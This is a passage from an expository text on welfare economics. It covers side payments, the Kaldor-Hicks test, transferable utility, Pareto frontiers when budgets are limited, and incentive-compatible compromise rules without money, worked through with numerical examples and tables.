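Money can, however, turn a change that harms one party into one that benefits both. Without a payment, moving from C to B gives party 1 a gain of 7 and party 2 a loss of 3, so party 2 would object. If party 1 pays 5 to party 2, each has a net gain of 2. B was already efficient without the payment, but party 2 now has a reason to accept the move.

This works only if the payment is made. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test, under which a change counts as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually pay them. The move from C to B passes this test because 7 is more than 3, even if party 2 receives no payment.

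In a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Glick and Lozada criticise the use of such tests in American law. A Pareto improvement has no losers, but a court case always has one, because the Constitution lets federal courts hear only real disputes. Scholars of law and economics therefore needed another definition of efficiency. Most claim to follow Kaldor and Hicks, but Glick and Lozada argue that they use a nineteenth-century idea of consumer surplus, which covers goals such as "wealth maximization". If a court chose B over C on these grounds and ordered no payment, the outcome would be efficient, but party 2 would be worse off than before.

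### What the lack of money costs

One way to measure the loss from having no side payments is to fix party 2's utility and find the most party 1 can get.

| Party 2 gets | Party 1's best with lotteries only | Party 1's best with payments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 6.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 2 |

Without money, the only way to give party 2 more than 5 is to choose C some of the time. C's total is 4 lower than B's, so choosing C instead of B half the time lowers the parties' total by 2 on average. Party 1 loses 7/3 units for each unit party 2 gains this way. With money, party 1 loses only one unit per unit gained, because the parties can keep B and party 1 can pay party 2 a dollar.

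When money moves freely, the parties gain nothing by randomising. No lottery over allocations has an expected total above 12, so both parties can do at least as well as they would under any given lottery by choosing B for certain and agreeing on a fixed payment. For example, tossing a coin to decide whether party 1 pays 0 or 4 is worth the same to both as a fixed payment of 2. Lotteries can become useful again if a party can't afford the payment it would need to make.

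### What the result assumes

The proof works only if a payment raises the recipient's utility by as much as it lowers the payer's, regardless of which alternative the parties choose or how much money has already changed hands. Economists call this assumption transferable utility.

Utility can be transferable even if a dollar initially adds more units to one person's utility than to another's, because the units are arbitrary. *The Pond Dilemma with Heterogeneous Relative Concerns* (2024) studies workers who care, to different degrees, about how their pay compares with a teammate's. An extra dollar might add one unit to one worker's utility and two to another's. Dividing the second worker's utility by two makes utility transferable between them without changing either worker's preferences.

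Rescaling doesn't help if the value of a dollar changes as money changes hands. Suppose each party in the running example loses one unit of utility for every dollar it pays but gains only half a unit for every dollar it receives. A tax might take the other half, or extra money might matter less to a party than the money it already has.

From B, payments from party 1 to party 2 now move the parties along a line of slope −1/2, and payments in the other direction move them along a line of slope −2. So the frontier is no longer straight. C is still inefficient, because B with a payment of 6.5 from party 1 gives (0.5, 8.25). But A is efficient again. To raise party 1's utility from 7 to 10, party 2 would have to pay 6, which is more than the 5 party 2 gains from having B instead of A. The frontier between B and A consists of lotteries, as it did without money.

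How many alternatives are efficient depends on how much of each dollar's value reaches the recipient:

| Utility gained per dollar received | Efficient alternatives |
|---|---|
| More than 3/5 | B |
| More than 3/7, up to 3/5 | A and B |
| 3/7 or less | A, B and C |

If this number is k, an alternative is efficient when it maximises a weighted sum for some ratio of weights between k and 1/k. When k is 1, only equal weights qualify, as when money moves freely. As k approaches zero, every positive ratio qualifies, as with lotteries alone. Costly payments fall between these two cases. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) surveys matching models that allow for taxes, bargaining frictions and risk aversion. These models specify which combinations of utilities each pair can reach, instead of a single total for the pair to divide.

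Quasi-linear utility is sufficient for a straight frontier but not necessary. In *Is utility transferable?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2015) call its implications, including risk neutrality and the absence of income effects, unrealistic. They use a weaker form, uᵢ = a(Q)·mᵢ + bᵢ, where Q is the goods a household shares. The value of a dollar, a(Q), may depend on the shared goods but must be the same for every member. The term bᵢ can differ between members and depend on the shared goods and on what each member consumes privately.

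Suppose a couple with $10,000 to spend can live in town or in the country. In town, each thousand dollars adds two units to the utility of whoever spends it. In the country it adds one, but living there also adds 4 units to one person's utility and 3 to the other's. Their total utility is 20 in town and 17 in the country, so they should live in town. With only $5,000, the totals would be 10 and 12, and they should live in the country. Their best choice depends on how much money they have together, which can't happen with quasi-linear utility. But the choice doesn't depend on how they divide the money, as long as each has enough to make the necessary payments.

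Chiappori and Gugl (2020), in *Transferable utility and demand functions*, give the exact condition for transferable utility in households that buy both shared and private goods. For any given prices and shared goods, it must be possible to write each member's utility as a constant plus a multiple of that member's private spending, with the same multiple for everyone. They conclude that the main drawback of assuming transferable utility is that it limits how much the members of a group can differ.

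### Risk aversion and shared losses

People can dislike risk and still have a frontier with a slope of −1. What matters is that a sure dollar raises the value they put on any risky prospect by a dollar:

U(ξ + c) = U(ξ) + c,

where ξ is a risky payoff and c a sure amount of money. Economists call this cash invariance, and call a utility function that has it, along with some standard properties, a monetary utility. U(ξ) is then the sure sum that a person considers as good as the risky payoff. The condition fails for people who mind a given risk less as they get richer.

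*Efficiency in Pure-Exchange Economies with Risk-Averse Monetary Utilities* (2024) explains that, with monetary utilities, the efficient ways to share a risk are again those that maximise an unweighted sum of utilities. Suppose one of two equally cautious insurers bears a small risk that it would pay $8 to get rid of. The cost of bearing a small risk grows roughly with the square of its size, so half the risk costs an insurer about $2. Splitting it lowers the total cost from $8 to $4. The second insurer would take half for any payment above $2, and the first would pay up to $6.

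Without a payment, the second insurer would lose by taking any of the risk, so leaving all of it with the first is efficient. In *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu*, Ogaku (2025) defines a separate kind of efficiency to account for the difference that payments make. Ogaku considers insurers who must divide a loss so that none of them profits from it. Side payments can break this restriction, because an insurer with a small share of the loss might be paid more than that share.

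Ogaku therefore distinguishes the division of the loss from the payments that follow it. A division is transfer-Pareto efficient if, combined with some set of payments that add up to zero, it is efficient among all combinations of divisions and payments. A division that is efficient with one such set of payments is efficient with every other. Ogaku proves that the transfer-Pareto efficient divisions are those that maximise the sum of the insurers' monetary utilities. The proof resembles the one at the start of this section, with divisions of the loss in place of alternatives.

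### Choosing a point on the line

Efficiency requires the two parties to choose B but does not determine how much one pays the other. In *Price & Choose* (2022), Echenique and Núñez proposed a procedure that determines the payment, and Ogaku extends it to insurance. One party sets a price for each alternative, and the prices must average zero. The other party chooses an alternative and pays its price, or receives money if the price is negative. The procedure assumes that each party knows the other's values.

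If party 1 sets the prices, party 2 can always get at least its average value for the four alternatives, 4.75. Party 1 does best by making every alternative worth exactly 4.75 to party 2 after payment, with prices of −4.75 for A, 0.25 for B, 3.25 for C and 1.25 for D. Party 1 then gets the most from B, which party 2 chooses in equilibrium, so party 1 gets 7.25 and party 2 gets 4.75. If party 2 sets the prices instead, party 1 gets its average of 5 and party 2 gets 7. Whoever sets the prices therefore gets all the value above the other party's average. Ogaku suggests letting the parties bid for the right to set the prices, so that they share this advantage equally.

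In *Compensatory Transfers in Two-Player Decision Problems*, Green (2005) bases the payment on what each party gives up by accepting the efficient alternative, B. Party 1 would get 3 more from A than from B, and party 2 would get 3 more from C than from B. Each party's claim is this difference minus t for every unit by which its preferred alternative lowers the total. A lowers the total by 2 and C lowers it by 4, so party 1's claim is 3 − 2t and party 2's is 3 − 4t, or zero if these are negative. The party with the larger claim receives half the difference between the claims.

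When t is zero, the claims cancel out and nobody pays. When t is 1/2, party 1 claims 2 and party 2 claims 1, so party 2 pays 0.5 and the result is (7.5, 4.5). Party 1 does better because A, which it gives up, is less wasteful than C.

Green derives this family of rules from three main axioms. The analogous axioms in Nash's theory of bargaining conflict with one another, but a rule can satisfy all three when utility is quasi-linear and the parties can pay each other. *Multi-utilitarianism in two-agent quasilinear social choice* (Chambers, 2005) describes a larger class of rules, each of which averages the results of rules with different welfare weights. One property Chambers requires is additivity, which means the parties get the same result whether they settle two unrelated questions together or separately.

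In the running example, these methods and Nash's compare as follows:

| Method | Payment made with B | Party 1 | Party 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's bargaining solution | Party 1 pays 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Party 1 sets prices | Party 2 pays 0.25 | 7.25 | 4.75 |
| Party 2 sets prices | Party 1 pays 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Green's rule, t = 0 | None | 7 | 5 |
| Green's rule, t = 1/2 | Party 2 pays 0.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

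The solutions all select B and divide a total of 12. Nash's solution splits the gain over disagreement equally, so a party with a better outside option gets more. Under Green's rule, the division here depends on the alternatives the parties reject, not on their outside options.

### Willingness and ability to pay

A common objection to adding up money values is that it favours people who are willing to pay more, often because they have more money. Suppose a rich man would pay $500 for a dose of medicine to relieve a mild pain, and a poor woman with a serious illness would pay $100, which is all she has. The sum of money values is higher if the man gets the dose.

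The usual reply is that efficiency doesn't determine how money is divided. If the woman owns the dose and is willing to sell it, the man has to pay her, and a high price could leave her much better off. The frontier in the running example includes (2, 10) as well as (10, 2), so someone who cares more about party 2 can still support B and ask for a larger payment to party 2.

This reply holds only if the payment is made. If the man owns the dose and keeps it, the woman gets nothing, and that outcome is efficient too. A planner who can't give her money may have reason to depart from the market outcome. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) studies planners who provide goods and give more weight to the welfare of people who are willing to pay less. If some people's weight is high enough, such a planner can achieve a higher weighted total of welfare than the unregulated market, though this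 need not make everyone better off.

The reply also assumes that the dose has a single money value to the woman. She can pay at most $100 for it, but if she already owned it, she might refuse to sell it for less than $5,000. In that case, it is efficient to leave the dose with whichever of the two starts with it. Quasi-linear utility rules this out because it implies that the most a person would pay for something equals the least they would accept for it. That is a poor approximation for the medicine, so we can't use the sum of money values to decide who should have the dose.

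## Limited money: the utilitarian segment and the surviving corners

To reach (2, 10) on the unlimited-money frontier, party 1 must pay $5, which it may not have. Suppose party 1 has only $2, party 2 has $1, and neither can borrow.

The parties start with budgets b₁ and b₂. After an agreement they hold amounts m₁ and m₂, which can't be negative and must add up to M = b₁ + b₂. Since utility includes all the money a party holds, disagreement now gives (4, 3) instead of (2, 2), and C without payment gives (2, 9) instead of (0, 8).

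### How money lengthens the frontier

The parties have two things to settle: a lottery over the alternatives and a division of the money. The lottery gives them some point in the triangle ABC. The division adds some point on the line from (0, 3), where party 2 holds everything, to (3, 0), where party 1 does. Neither choice restricts the other, so the feasible set contains every sum of a point in the triangle and a point on the line. Mathematicians call this a Minkowski sum. (If the division depends on which alternative the lottery selects, only its average matters, and the average is on the same line.)

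Welfare weights again show which of these points are efficient. If r is party 1's weight divided by party 2's, the weighted sum of an allocation is

r·v₁(a) + v₂(a) + r·m₁ + m₂.

The first two terms depend only on the alternative, and the last two depend only on the money. So the best alternative for any r is the same as without money, and all the money should go to the party with the larger weight.

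| r | Alternative | Who holds the $3 | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3/7 | C | Party 2 | (0, 11) |
| Between 3/7 and 1 | B | Party 2 | (7, 8) |
| Exactly 1 | B | Any division | From (7, 8) to (10, 5) |
| Between 1 and 5/3 | B | Party 1 | (10, 5) |
| Above 5/3 | A | Party 1 | (13, 0) |

Two alternatives still tie when r is 3/7 or 5/3, so the frontier has corners at (0, 11), (7, 8), (10, 5) and (13, 0), and the edges between them have slopes of −3/7, −1 and −5/3. In the diagram, the number after each letter shows which party holds all the money. The point c is C with no payment, and x is disagreement.

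```
Party 2
11 | C2
10 |
 9 |         c
 8 |                             B2
 7 |
 6 |
 5 |                                         B1
 4 |
 3 |                 x
 2 |
 1 |
 0 |                                                     A1
   +--------------------------------------------------------
     0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10  11  12  13

Party 1
```

The same construction works for any two-party problem. It cuts the no-money frontier at the utilitarian alternative, where the slope passes −1. It then shifts the left part up by M and the right part rightward by M, and joins the two ends with a straight line. This line, the utilitarian segment, has slope −1 and horizontal length M. If several alternatives tie for the highest total, the no-money frontier already has an edge with slope −1, and money adds M to that edge's horizontal length.

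| M | C, party 2 holds M | B, party 2 holds M | B, party 1 holds M | A, party 1 holds M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 8) | (7, 5) | (7, 5) | (10, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 11) | (7, 8) | (10, 5) | (13, 0) |
| 8 | (0, 16) | (7, 13) | (15, 5) | (18, 0) |
| 100 | (0, 108) | (7, 105) | (107, 5) | (110, 0) |

At M = 0 the segment shrinks to a point, and the frontier is the same as with lotteries alone. As M grows, the segment gets longer while the two outer edges keep their size and slope. A and C therefore remain efficient at every finite M. They stop being efficient only when money is unlimited, because then nobody can hold all of it.

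An efficient outcome need not have the highest total utility. *Public Goods and Private Goods*, a set of lecture notes, describes a 2011 exam question about two flatmates, A and B, who share the housework and have no money to exchange. A dislikes housework more than B does. The sum of their utilities is highest when A works about 0.8 hours and B about 1.4, and many otherwise strong students assumed that every efficient arrangement maximises this sum. But giving B's utility four times the weight of A's leads to another efficient arrangement, in which A works 1.3 hours and B 1.1.

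### Why the outer corners need all the money on one side

C is efficient only if party 2 holds all the money. Suppose the parties are going to choose C and party 1 still has money. Moving from C to B costs party 2 $3 and gains party 1 $7, so shifting ten percentage points of probability from C to B costs party 2 $0.30 and is worth $0.70 to party 1. Party 1 can buy that shift for $0.50, which benefits both. A similar trade is available whenever C has some chance of being chosen and party 1 has any money left.

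The general proof uses the weights that support an efficient allocation. If the allocation's alternative isn't utilitarian, these weights must be unequal, because equal weights select only utilitarian alternatives. All the money must then go to the party with the larger weight. That party also prefers the chosen alternative to any utilitarian one, since otherwise the utilitarian alternative would have a higher weighted sum.

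C without a payment gives (2, 9). This is inefficient because both parties would do better if party 1 handed over its $2 and they then tossed a coin between B and C, which gives (3.5, 9.5). But if party 1 hands over its $2 and the parties choose C for certain, the result is (0, 11), which is efficient.

In this literal sense, a transfer can make an inefficient allocation efficient. It takes away the money party 1 could have used to buy a chance of B, which leaves party 1 worse off. Party 1 would never agree to the transfer, since walking away is worth 4. D stays inefficient however the parties divide the $3, because a lottery dominates it even without money.

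In an efficient lottery between B and C, party 1 must pay its $2 whether the lottery selects B or C. If it does so for a 3/4 chance of B, the parties get (5.25, 8.75) on average. Paying only when a fair coin selects B may seem fairer, but it gives both parties less, (4.5, 8.5). Party 1 gains more from a higher chance of B than from keeping its money when C is selected.

The rule also depends on lotteries being available. Suppose the parties choose C and party 1 pays $1 and keeps $1, which gives (1, 10). No allocation without a lottery dominates this one, because party 2 can get at most 9 from D and 8 from B. But both parties do better with a lottery in which party 1 pays $2 for a 1/4 chance of B instead of C, which gives (1.75, 10.25).

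Bergstrom (1998), in *Allocation and Distribution*, a lecture on public finance, finds a similar frontier for two people who share a public good. Together they start with three units of a private good and can convert it one for one into an amount Y of the public good. Each person's utility is the private good they hold plus √Y. The sum of utilities is highest when Y is 1, which leaves two units of the private good to divide, so the utilitarian segment runs from (3, 1) to (1, 3). Beyond either end, one person holds all of the private good and Y is below 1. If person 1 could decide alone, he would choose Y = 1/4, for utilities of (3.25, 0.5). These outer parts of the frontier are curved because Y can take any value.

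Bergstrom then allows only two amounts of the public good, 1 and 1/4, and no lotteries. Some allocations with the smaller amount are efficient even though both people hold some of the private good. One gives (3.125, 0.625), and nothing with Y = 1 dominates it because person 1 can get at most 3 when Y = 1. But a coin toss between (3, 1) and (3.25, 0.5) gives (3.125, 0.75) on average, so that allocation is no longer efficient once lotteries are allowed.

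A legal cap on payments works like a budget, because the frontier depends only on how much each party can pay. If party 1 is rich but can legally pay at most $2, C is efficient only when party 1 pays the full $2.

Limits on payments can also decide whether a change benefits everyone. Moving from C to B for certain lowers party 2's payoff by 3, and party 1 can pay only 2, so party 2 would refuse. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) describes this problem in a model where groups of players can merge by binding agreement. If one player's payoff falls steeply when everyone merges, and a cap stops the others from compensating her, the merger is no longer a Pareto improvement. The players may then settle permanently in separate groups, which can't happen in the version with unlimited transfers. But a cap can also make blocking a merger unprofitable, and the paper leaves open which effect is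 larger.

### Whether the parties' favourites are utilitarian

Van Damme and Lang divide the frontier in the same way, into a utilitarian part with slope −1 and a non-utilitarian part. They then ask whether each party's favourite alternative is utilitarian. Changing the list of alternatives in the running example, with M still at 3, produces each possibility:

| Alternatives | Utilitarian favourites | Corners of the frontier |
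|---|---|---|
| A at (10, 0) and C raised to (0, 10) | Both | (0, 13), (13, 0) |
| A at (10, 0) and C at (0, 8) | Party 1's only | (0, 11), (10, 3), (13, 0) |
| A, B, C and D as before | Neither | (0, 11), (7, 8), (10, 5), (13, 0) |

If both favourites are utilitarian, the frontier is a straight line with slope −1. Van Damme and Lang call this a surplus division problem. Lotteries and money are interchangeable, because moving ten percentage points of probability from C to A transfers one unit of utility from party 2 to party 1, just as paying a dollar does. Money only makes the line longer, and every efficient outcome is utilitarian even if the parties have no money.

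If A is the only utilitarian outcome, the utilitarian segment runs from (10, 3) to (13, 0). To the left of this segment, party 2 holds all the money and the parties randomise between A and C. This edge has a slope of −4/5, so party 1 loses $1.25 of utility for every dollar of utility that party 2 gains. Party 1 would prefer to pay in cash, but it has no money left.

If neither favourite is utilitarian, as in the original example, the frontier has non-utilitarian stretches at both ends. It then has at least three edges: one with slope −1, one flatter and one steeper. The flatter edge is due to party 1's lack of money, and the steeper one to party 2's.

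### A buyer who cannot afford the price

Van Damme and Lang's framework also covers a sale, with "trade" and "no trade" as the two alternatives. Take the painting that is worth $30 to its owner and $50 to a buyer. The buyer has $40 and the owner has $10. With the buyer's utility first, the frontier has three corners:

- (0, 80), if the owner keeps the painting and holds all $50
- (50, 50), if the buyer gets the painting and the owner holds all $50
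- (100, 0), if the buyer gets both the painting and all $50

The utilitarian part joins the last two corners. The non-utilitarian part joins the first two and consists of agreements in which the buyer pays all their money for a chance of getting the painting. The outcome in which the owner has both the painting and all the money is efficient, even though the buyer values the painting more, because the buyer has nothing left to offer for it.

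Without a trade, the payoffs are (40, 40), so the buyer would never accept the corner at (0, 80). But he would accept some of the lotteries. He would pay up to his whole $40 for an 80% chance of the painting, because that chance is worth $40 to him. This gives the owner 56, compared with 50 from a certain sale at $40, the highest price the buyer can afford.

Lotteries matter more if the buyer has only $25. A certain sale is then impossible, because the owner will not sell for less than $30. But if the buyer pays $25 for a 2/3 chance of the painting, he expects to gain $8.33. The owner receives $25 and gives up a 2/3 chance of something worth $30, for an expected gain of $5. Any chance between 1/2 and 5/6 would leave both better off than no trade. The total gain from this lottery is $13.33, compared with $20 from a certain sale if the buyer could afford one.

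| Buyer's money | Efficient agreements that both would accept |
|---|---|
| Less than $30 | Only lotteries in which the buyer pays everything |
| From $30 to just under $50 | Some of these lotteries, and some certain sales |
| $50 or more | Only certain sales |

Budgets cause the same difficulty in auctions. *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (2013) mentions privatisations in Eastern Europe and sales of radio spectrum in the United States, where the values were large enough to exhaust a bidder's cash. The sum of the bidders' values is a poor standard for such auctions. When a bidder with a high value and little money loses to one with a lower value, there may be no trade between them that would make both better off. Shahar Dobzinski, Ron Lavi and Noam Nisan therefore proposed judging these auctions by Pareto efficiency, counting the auctioneer as one of the parties.

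### How much money is enough

The parties can avoid the non-utilitarian parts of the frontier even with limited money, as long as they have enough that every agreement on those parts would leave one party worse off than disagreement would.

In the running example, disagreement gives party 1 a utility of 2 + b₁ and party 2 a utility of 2 + b₂. Party 1 gets less than 7 on the frontier to the left of the utilitarian segment, so it would reject every outcome there if b₁ is at least 5. Party 2 gets less than 5 to the right of the segment, so it would reject every outcome there if b₂ is at least 3. When both conditions hold, every efficient outcome that both parties would accept is utilitarian.

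These amounts are what each party gains from B compared with disagreement, before any payment. A party that can pay its whole gain can offer as large a concession in cash as it would ever be willing to make, so it never has to concede a chance of a worse alternative instead. With a single utilitarian alternative a*, and with dᵢ for party i's disagreement payoff before counting money, the condition is

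bᵢ ≥ vᵢ(a*) − dᵢ for each party i.

With budgets of $2 and $1, the condition fails for both parties. The acceptable part of the frontier runs from about (4, 9.3) to (11.2, 3) and includes lotteries at both ends. At one end, party 1 pays $2 for a 4/7 chance of B and a 3/7 chance of C. At the other, party 2 pays $1 for a 3/5 chance of B and a 2/5 chance of A.

The initial division of the money matters as well as the total. If party 1 has $8 and party 2 has nothing, the frontier is the same as with budgets of $5 and $3, because M is 8 in both cases. But the disagreement point moves from (7, 5) to (10, 2), and some lotteries between A and B become acceptable. Party 2 would accept up to a 60% chance of A, the same limit as if neither party had any money.

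Sometimes only one party's budget matters. If A and C are the only alternatives, party 1 needs $8, because it gains 8 from A compared with disagreement. Party 2 needs no money, because A is party 1's favourite and party 2 has no reason to trade a chance of another alternative for it.

All of this assumes that the parties know each other's outside options. In that case, budgets of 5 and 3 are enough for them to reach every point on the unlimited-money line that both would accept. Van Damme and Lang's theorem about private outside options requires a stricter condition on budgets.

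## Private preferences without money: probability as the means of payment

So far the parties have known each other's payoffs. Suppose now that each party privately knows how much it likes the compromise, and that they can't pay each other. *Efficient compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) begins with two partners choosing a restaurant. One ranks Italian first, English second and Chinese last, and the other has the opposite ranking. Whether they should choose the English restaurant depends on how much each of them likes it, but each may gain by understating this. Partners rarely pay each other to settle such disagreements, and voters don't make payments when they cast their ballots.

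In the model, each party's favourite is worth 1 to it and its worst alternative is worth 0:

| | Party 1 | Party 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | t₁ | t₂ |
| C | 0 | 1 |

Both parties know the rankings, but only party 1 knows t₁ and only party 2 knows t₂. These types are independent draws from the same distribution, which covers all values between 0 and 1. Both parties must participate. If we leave D out of the running example and divide party 1's utilities by 10 and party 2's by 8, we get this table with t₁ = 0.7 and t₂ = 0.625.

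With equal welfare weights on this scale, A and C each give a total welfare of 1 and B gives t₁ + t₂, so the first-best rule chooses B exactly when t₁ + t₂ exceeds 1. When the sum is below 1, A, C and every lottery between them are equally good, so the rule can adjust the odds between A and C to reward honesty.

### Paying for the compromise

An obvious rule asks both parties for their types, chooses B if the reports add up to more than 1, and otherwise tosses a coin between A and C. Suppose party 2 is honest and its type is uniform, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If party 1 reports r, it gets B with probability r and A with probability (1 − r)/2, so it expects

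r·t₁ + (1 − r)/2.

Party 1 gives up half a percentage point of A for each extra percentage point of B. It therefore does best to report 1 if it values B at more than 1/2, and 0 if it values B at less. A party that values B at 0.51 makes the same report as one that values it at 0.99.

For parties to report their types honestly, the chance of their favourite that they give up for each extra percentage point of B has to rise with the amount of B they get. A party of type t must be just willing to give up t percentage points of its favourite for its last percentage point of B. Parties with lower types then don't want that last point, and parties with higher types want more. If the extra chance of B came only from a party's least favourite alternative, the party would always claim to love B.

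A party's chance of getting its favourite thus works like money, and B works like a public good, which both parties enjoy no matter who pays for it. To make the analogy exact, Börgers and Postl start from a coin toss between A and C, which gives each party a 1/2 chance of its favourite. A party's payment is the part of this chance it gives up, and the probability of B is the sum of the two payments. A party can't give up more than its 1/2, because probabilities can't be negative, and it can't receive more than another 1/2.

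### Why no first-best rule is honest

With unequal weights, the party with the lower weight has no chance of its favourite to give up in exchange for a higher chance of B. Suppose party 1's weight is 0.6 and party 2's is 0.4. A then has a weighted sum of 0.6 and C only 0.4, so the first-best rule never chooses C, whatever party 2 reports. Party 2 therefore loses nothing by raising the chance of B. If party 1's type is uniform, party 2 gets B two-thirds of the time by claiming t₂ = 1 and never by claiming t₂ = 0, so it always claims 1. The same happens with any other unequal weights.

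With equal weights both parties can pay, but they can't pay enough. If types are uniform, the first-best rule gives a party of type t a chance t of B, because the other party's type exceeds 1 − t with that probability. Honesty requires the chance of the party's favourite to fall at rate t as t rises, so this chance must be some constant minus t²/2. A party of type 1 gets B for certain and has no chance left for its favourite, so the constant is 1/2. The three alternatives then need these average probabilities:

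- 1/3 for A, the average of (1 − t²)/2
- 1/3 for C, for the same reason
- 1/2 for B, the chance that the two types add up to more than 1

These add up to 7/6, so an honest first-best rule would need a sixth more probability than there is.

Börgers and Postl use an imaginary rule to prove the result for other distributions. The rule chooses B if the reports add up to more than 1. Otherwise it gives A a "probability" of 1 − t₂ and C a "probability" of 1 − t₁. Party 1 then gets t₁ if the rule chooses B and 1 − t₂ if it doesn't, so it wants B exactly when t₁ + t₂ exceeds 1. This is also when the rule chooses B, so party 1 has no reason to lie, and the same holds for party 2.

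But when t₁ + t₂ is below 1, the rule's probabilities add up to 2 − t₁ − t₂, which is more than 1. For example, if t₁ is 0.3 and t₂ is 0.4, the probability of A would have to be 0.6 and that of C 0.7. Every honest first-best rule must have the same average probabilities as this one, because honesty determines how fast the chance of a party's favourite falls as its type rises, and that chance must reach zero for a party that is certain of B. So no honest first-best rule can exist.

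With uniform types, the shortfall of 1/6 would disappear if every party gave up another 1/12 of its favourite regardless of its report. A flat fee doesn't affect anyone's reason to be honest. But parties with types above about 0.91 have less than 1/12 left, because they have already spent almost everything on B. (With money, they could pay the fee in cash.)

Letting the welfare weights depend on the parties' types doesn't seem to help. If each party's weight equals its type, a party that values B at less than 0.5 can raise both its chance of B and its chance of its favourite by claiming 0.5. If the weight is 1 minus the type, such a party does best by claiming 0. Börgers and Postl expect the same failure for most other weights, but they don't prove it.

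### More parties and more alternatives

Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, prove a similar result for any number of parties and alternatives. Without side payments, a rule is both ex-ante efficient and incentive compatible only if it is dictatorial, meaning that it always chooses the same party's favourite. Their result allows the parties' types to be correlated. With money, a designer can sometimes use this correlation to reach the first-best. Börgers and Postl left open whether correlation would also help without money.

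An ex-ante efficient rule maximises a weighted sum of utilities. Unless one party has all the weight, some party has a positive weight of at most half the total. That party gains by reporting 1 for its best alternative and 0 for its worst, whatever it really values them at. For example, a voter who values two candidates at 0.6 and 0.5 would score them 1 and 0. If all voters do this, a system meant to record how strongly they feel becomes an ordinary majority vote.

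The theorem doesn't quite include Börgers and Postl's result, because it assumes that the values of the best and worst alternatives also vary. This makes impossibility easier to prove. Someone who values three alternatives at 1, 0.5 and 0 has the same preferences over lotteries as someone who values them at 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so their choices between lotteries can't distinguish them. But the first person's gains add twice as much to a weighted sum. In Börgers and Postl's model, any two types of a party rank some lotteries differently, yet the first-best still can't be achieved.

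Both results are about a single decision. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that parties who face many independent copies of the same problem can come close to any ex-ante efficient rule. The parties report on all the copies together, and the mechanism limits how often each can make a given report. For example, a couple who eat out every week could let each partner call the English restaurant unbearable only a few times a year. Each would then save the claim for the evenings when it mattered most.

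### How much honesty costs

Börgers and Postl computed the second-best rule with 80 equally spaced types for each party by solving a linear programme. Its unknowns are the probabilities of A, B and C for each of the 6,400 pairs of types.

With uniform types and equal weights, the second-best rule is almost the same as the first-best. It chooses B in the same cases, except that it never does so if either party hardly likes B (a type of 11/160, about 0.07, or less), even if the other party's type is close to 1. The welfare loss is about 0.015%.

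To see why such a small change is enough, suppose the rule rejects B whenever either type is below some small c. Even a party of type 1 can then no longer be certain of B. When the other party's type is below c, the rule can choose that other party's favourite, so a party of type 1 expects only 1 − c. This lowers the chance of its favourite that each party needs on average by about c. The total probability required falls from 7/6 to

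7/6 − 2c + c² + (2/3)c³,

which equals 1 when c is about 0.087. Welfare, meanwhile, falls by only c³/3, because the rule rejects a worthwhile compromise in less than 1% of cases, and in those cases B is better than A or C by at most c. Börgers and Postl show that this is the best rule within a simple two-parameter family. It loses about 0.019%.

The paper compares these losses with those in the public-good version of the problem, where payments are unlimited but each party can refuse to take part. If either refuses, a coin toss decides between A and C, which is worth 1/2 to each party. The second-best rule chooses B only when t₁ + t₂ exceeds 1.25, and loses about 2.23%. (The paper defines a parameter a as the threshold minus 1 but gives its value as 1.25, which should be 0.25.) The same rule also works when the parties can pay only in probability, so the compromise problem would also lose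 about 2.23% if each party could insist on the coin toss.

These percentages depend on the arbitrary zero of the utility scale. Adding 10 to each party's utilities would make every loss look tiny. A better comparison is with the best rule that ignores the reports. With uniform types, always choosing B or always tossing a coin gives an average total of 1, while the first-best gives 7/6.

| Rule | Average total utility | Share of the possible gain lost |
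|---|---|---|
| Ignore the reports | 1.0000 | 100% |
| Choose B if both accept it, otherwise toss a coin | 1.1250 | 25% |
| Second-best if each party can insist on the coin toss | 1.1406 | 15.6% |
| Second-best | 1.1665 | 0.1% |
| First-best | 1.1667 | 0% |

So the loss is still very small on this measure, but the right to insist on a coin toss greatly reduces what the parties can gain. The simple vote in the second row already captures three-quarters of the possible gain. It also gives the parties no reason to misreport their preferences, because a party's vote matters only when the other accepts B, and the party is then choosing between B and a coin toss worth 1/2.

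Börgers and Postl repeated the calculation for 100 distributions of types, still with equal weights, and the raw loss was always below 0.025%. But the second-best rule is hard to use. Its designer has to know the distribution of types, and the odds it sets between A and C follow no visible pattern.

Inducing honest reports loses much more welfare when the weights are unequal. The party with the smaller weight needs some probability of its favourite that it can give up, so the rule must sometimes choose that favourite, which the first-best never does. As the weights move apart, each such choice loses more welfare, but B is also first-best less often, so the rule needs to reward honesty less. The loss therefore rises and then falls, peaking at about 5% for uniform types. Always choosing the favourite of the party with the larger weight loses at most a seventh of first-best welfare, so a 5%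 loss is at least a third of the first-best's maximum gain over that simple rule.

A formula for the second-best rule is hard to find because each party cares only about its average chances given its own type, and not all averages come from an actual rule. Suppose each party is equally likely to be keen or cool on B, and each must get B for certain if keen and never if cool. Both requirements imply that the rule chooses B half the time, but no rule can meet both, because when party 1 is keen and party 2 is cool, it would have to choose B and also not choose it. *Reduced-Form Allocations with Complementarity* (Lang 2022) gives a finite list of inequalities that determine exactly which averages are possible, provided one of the two parties has only two types.

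### Using one object to pay for another

Probability can serve as a means of payment only when there are more than two alternatives. With two, raising the chance of one lowers the chance of the other by the same amount, so everyone asks for their favourite. As Kikuchi and Koriyama report, Yaron Azrieli and Semin Kim proved in 2014 that the best incentive-compatible rules for two alternatives and independent types are weighted majority votes, which ignore how strongly people feel.

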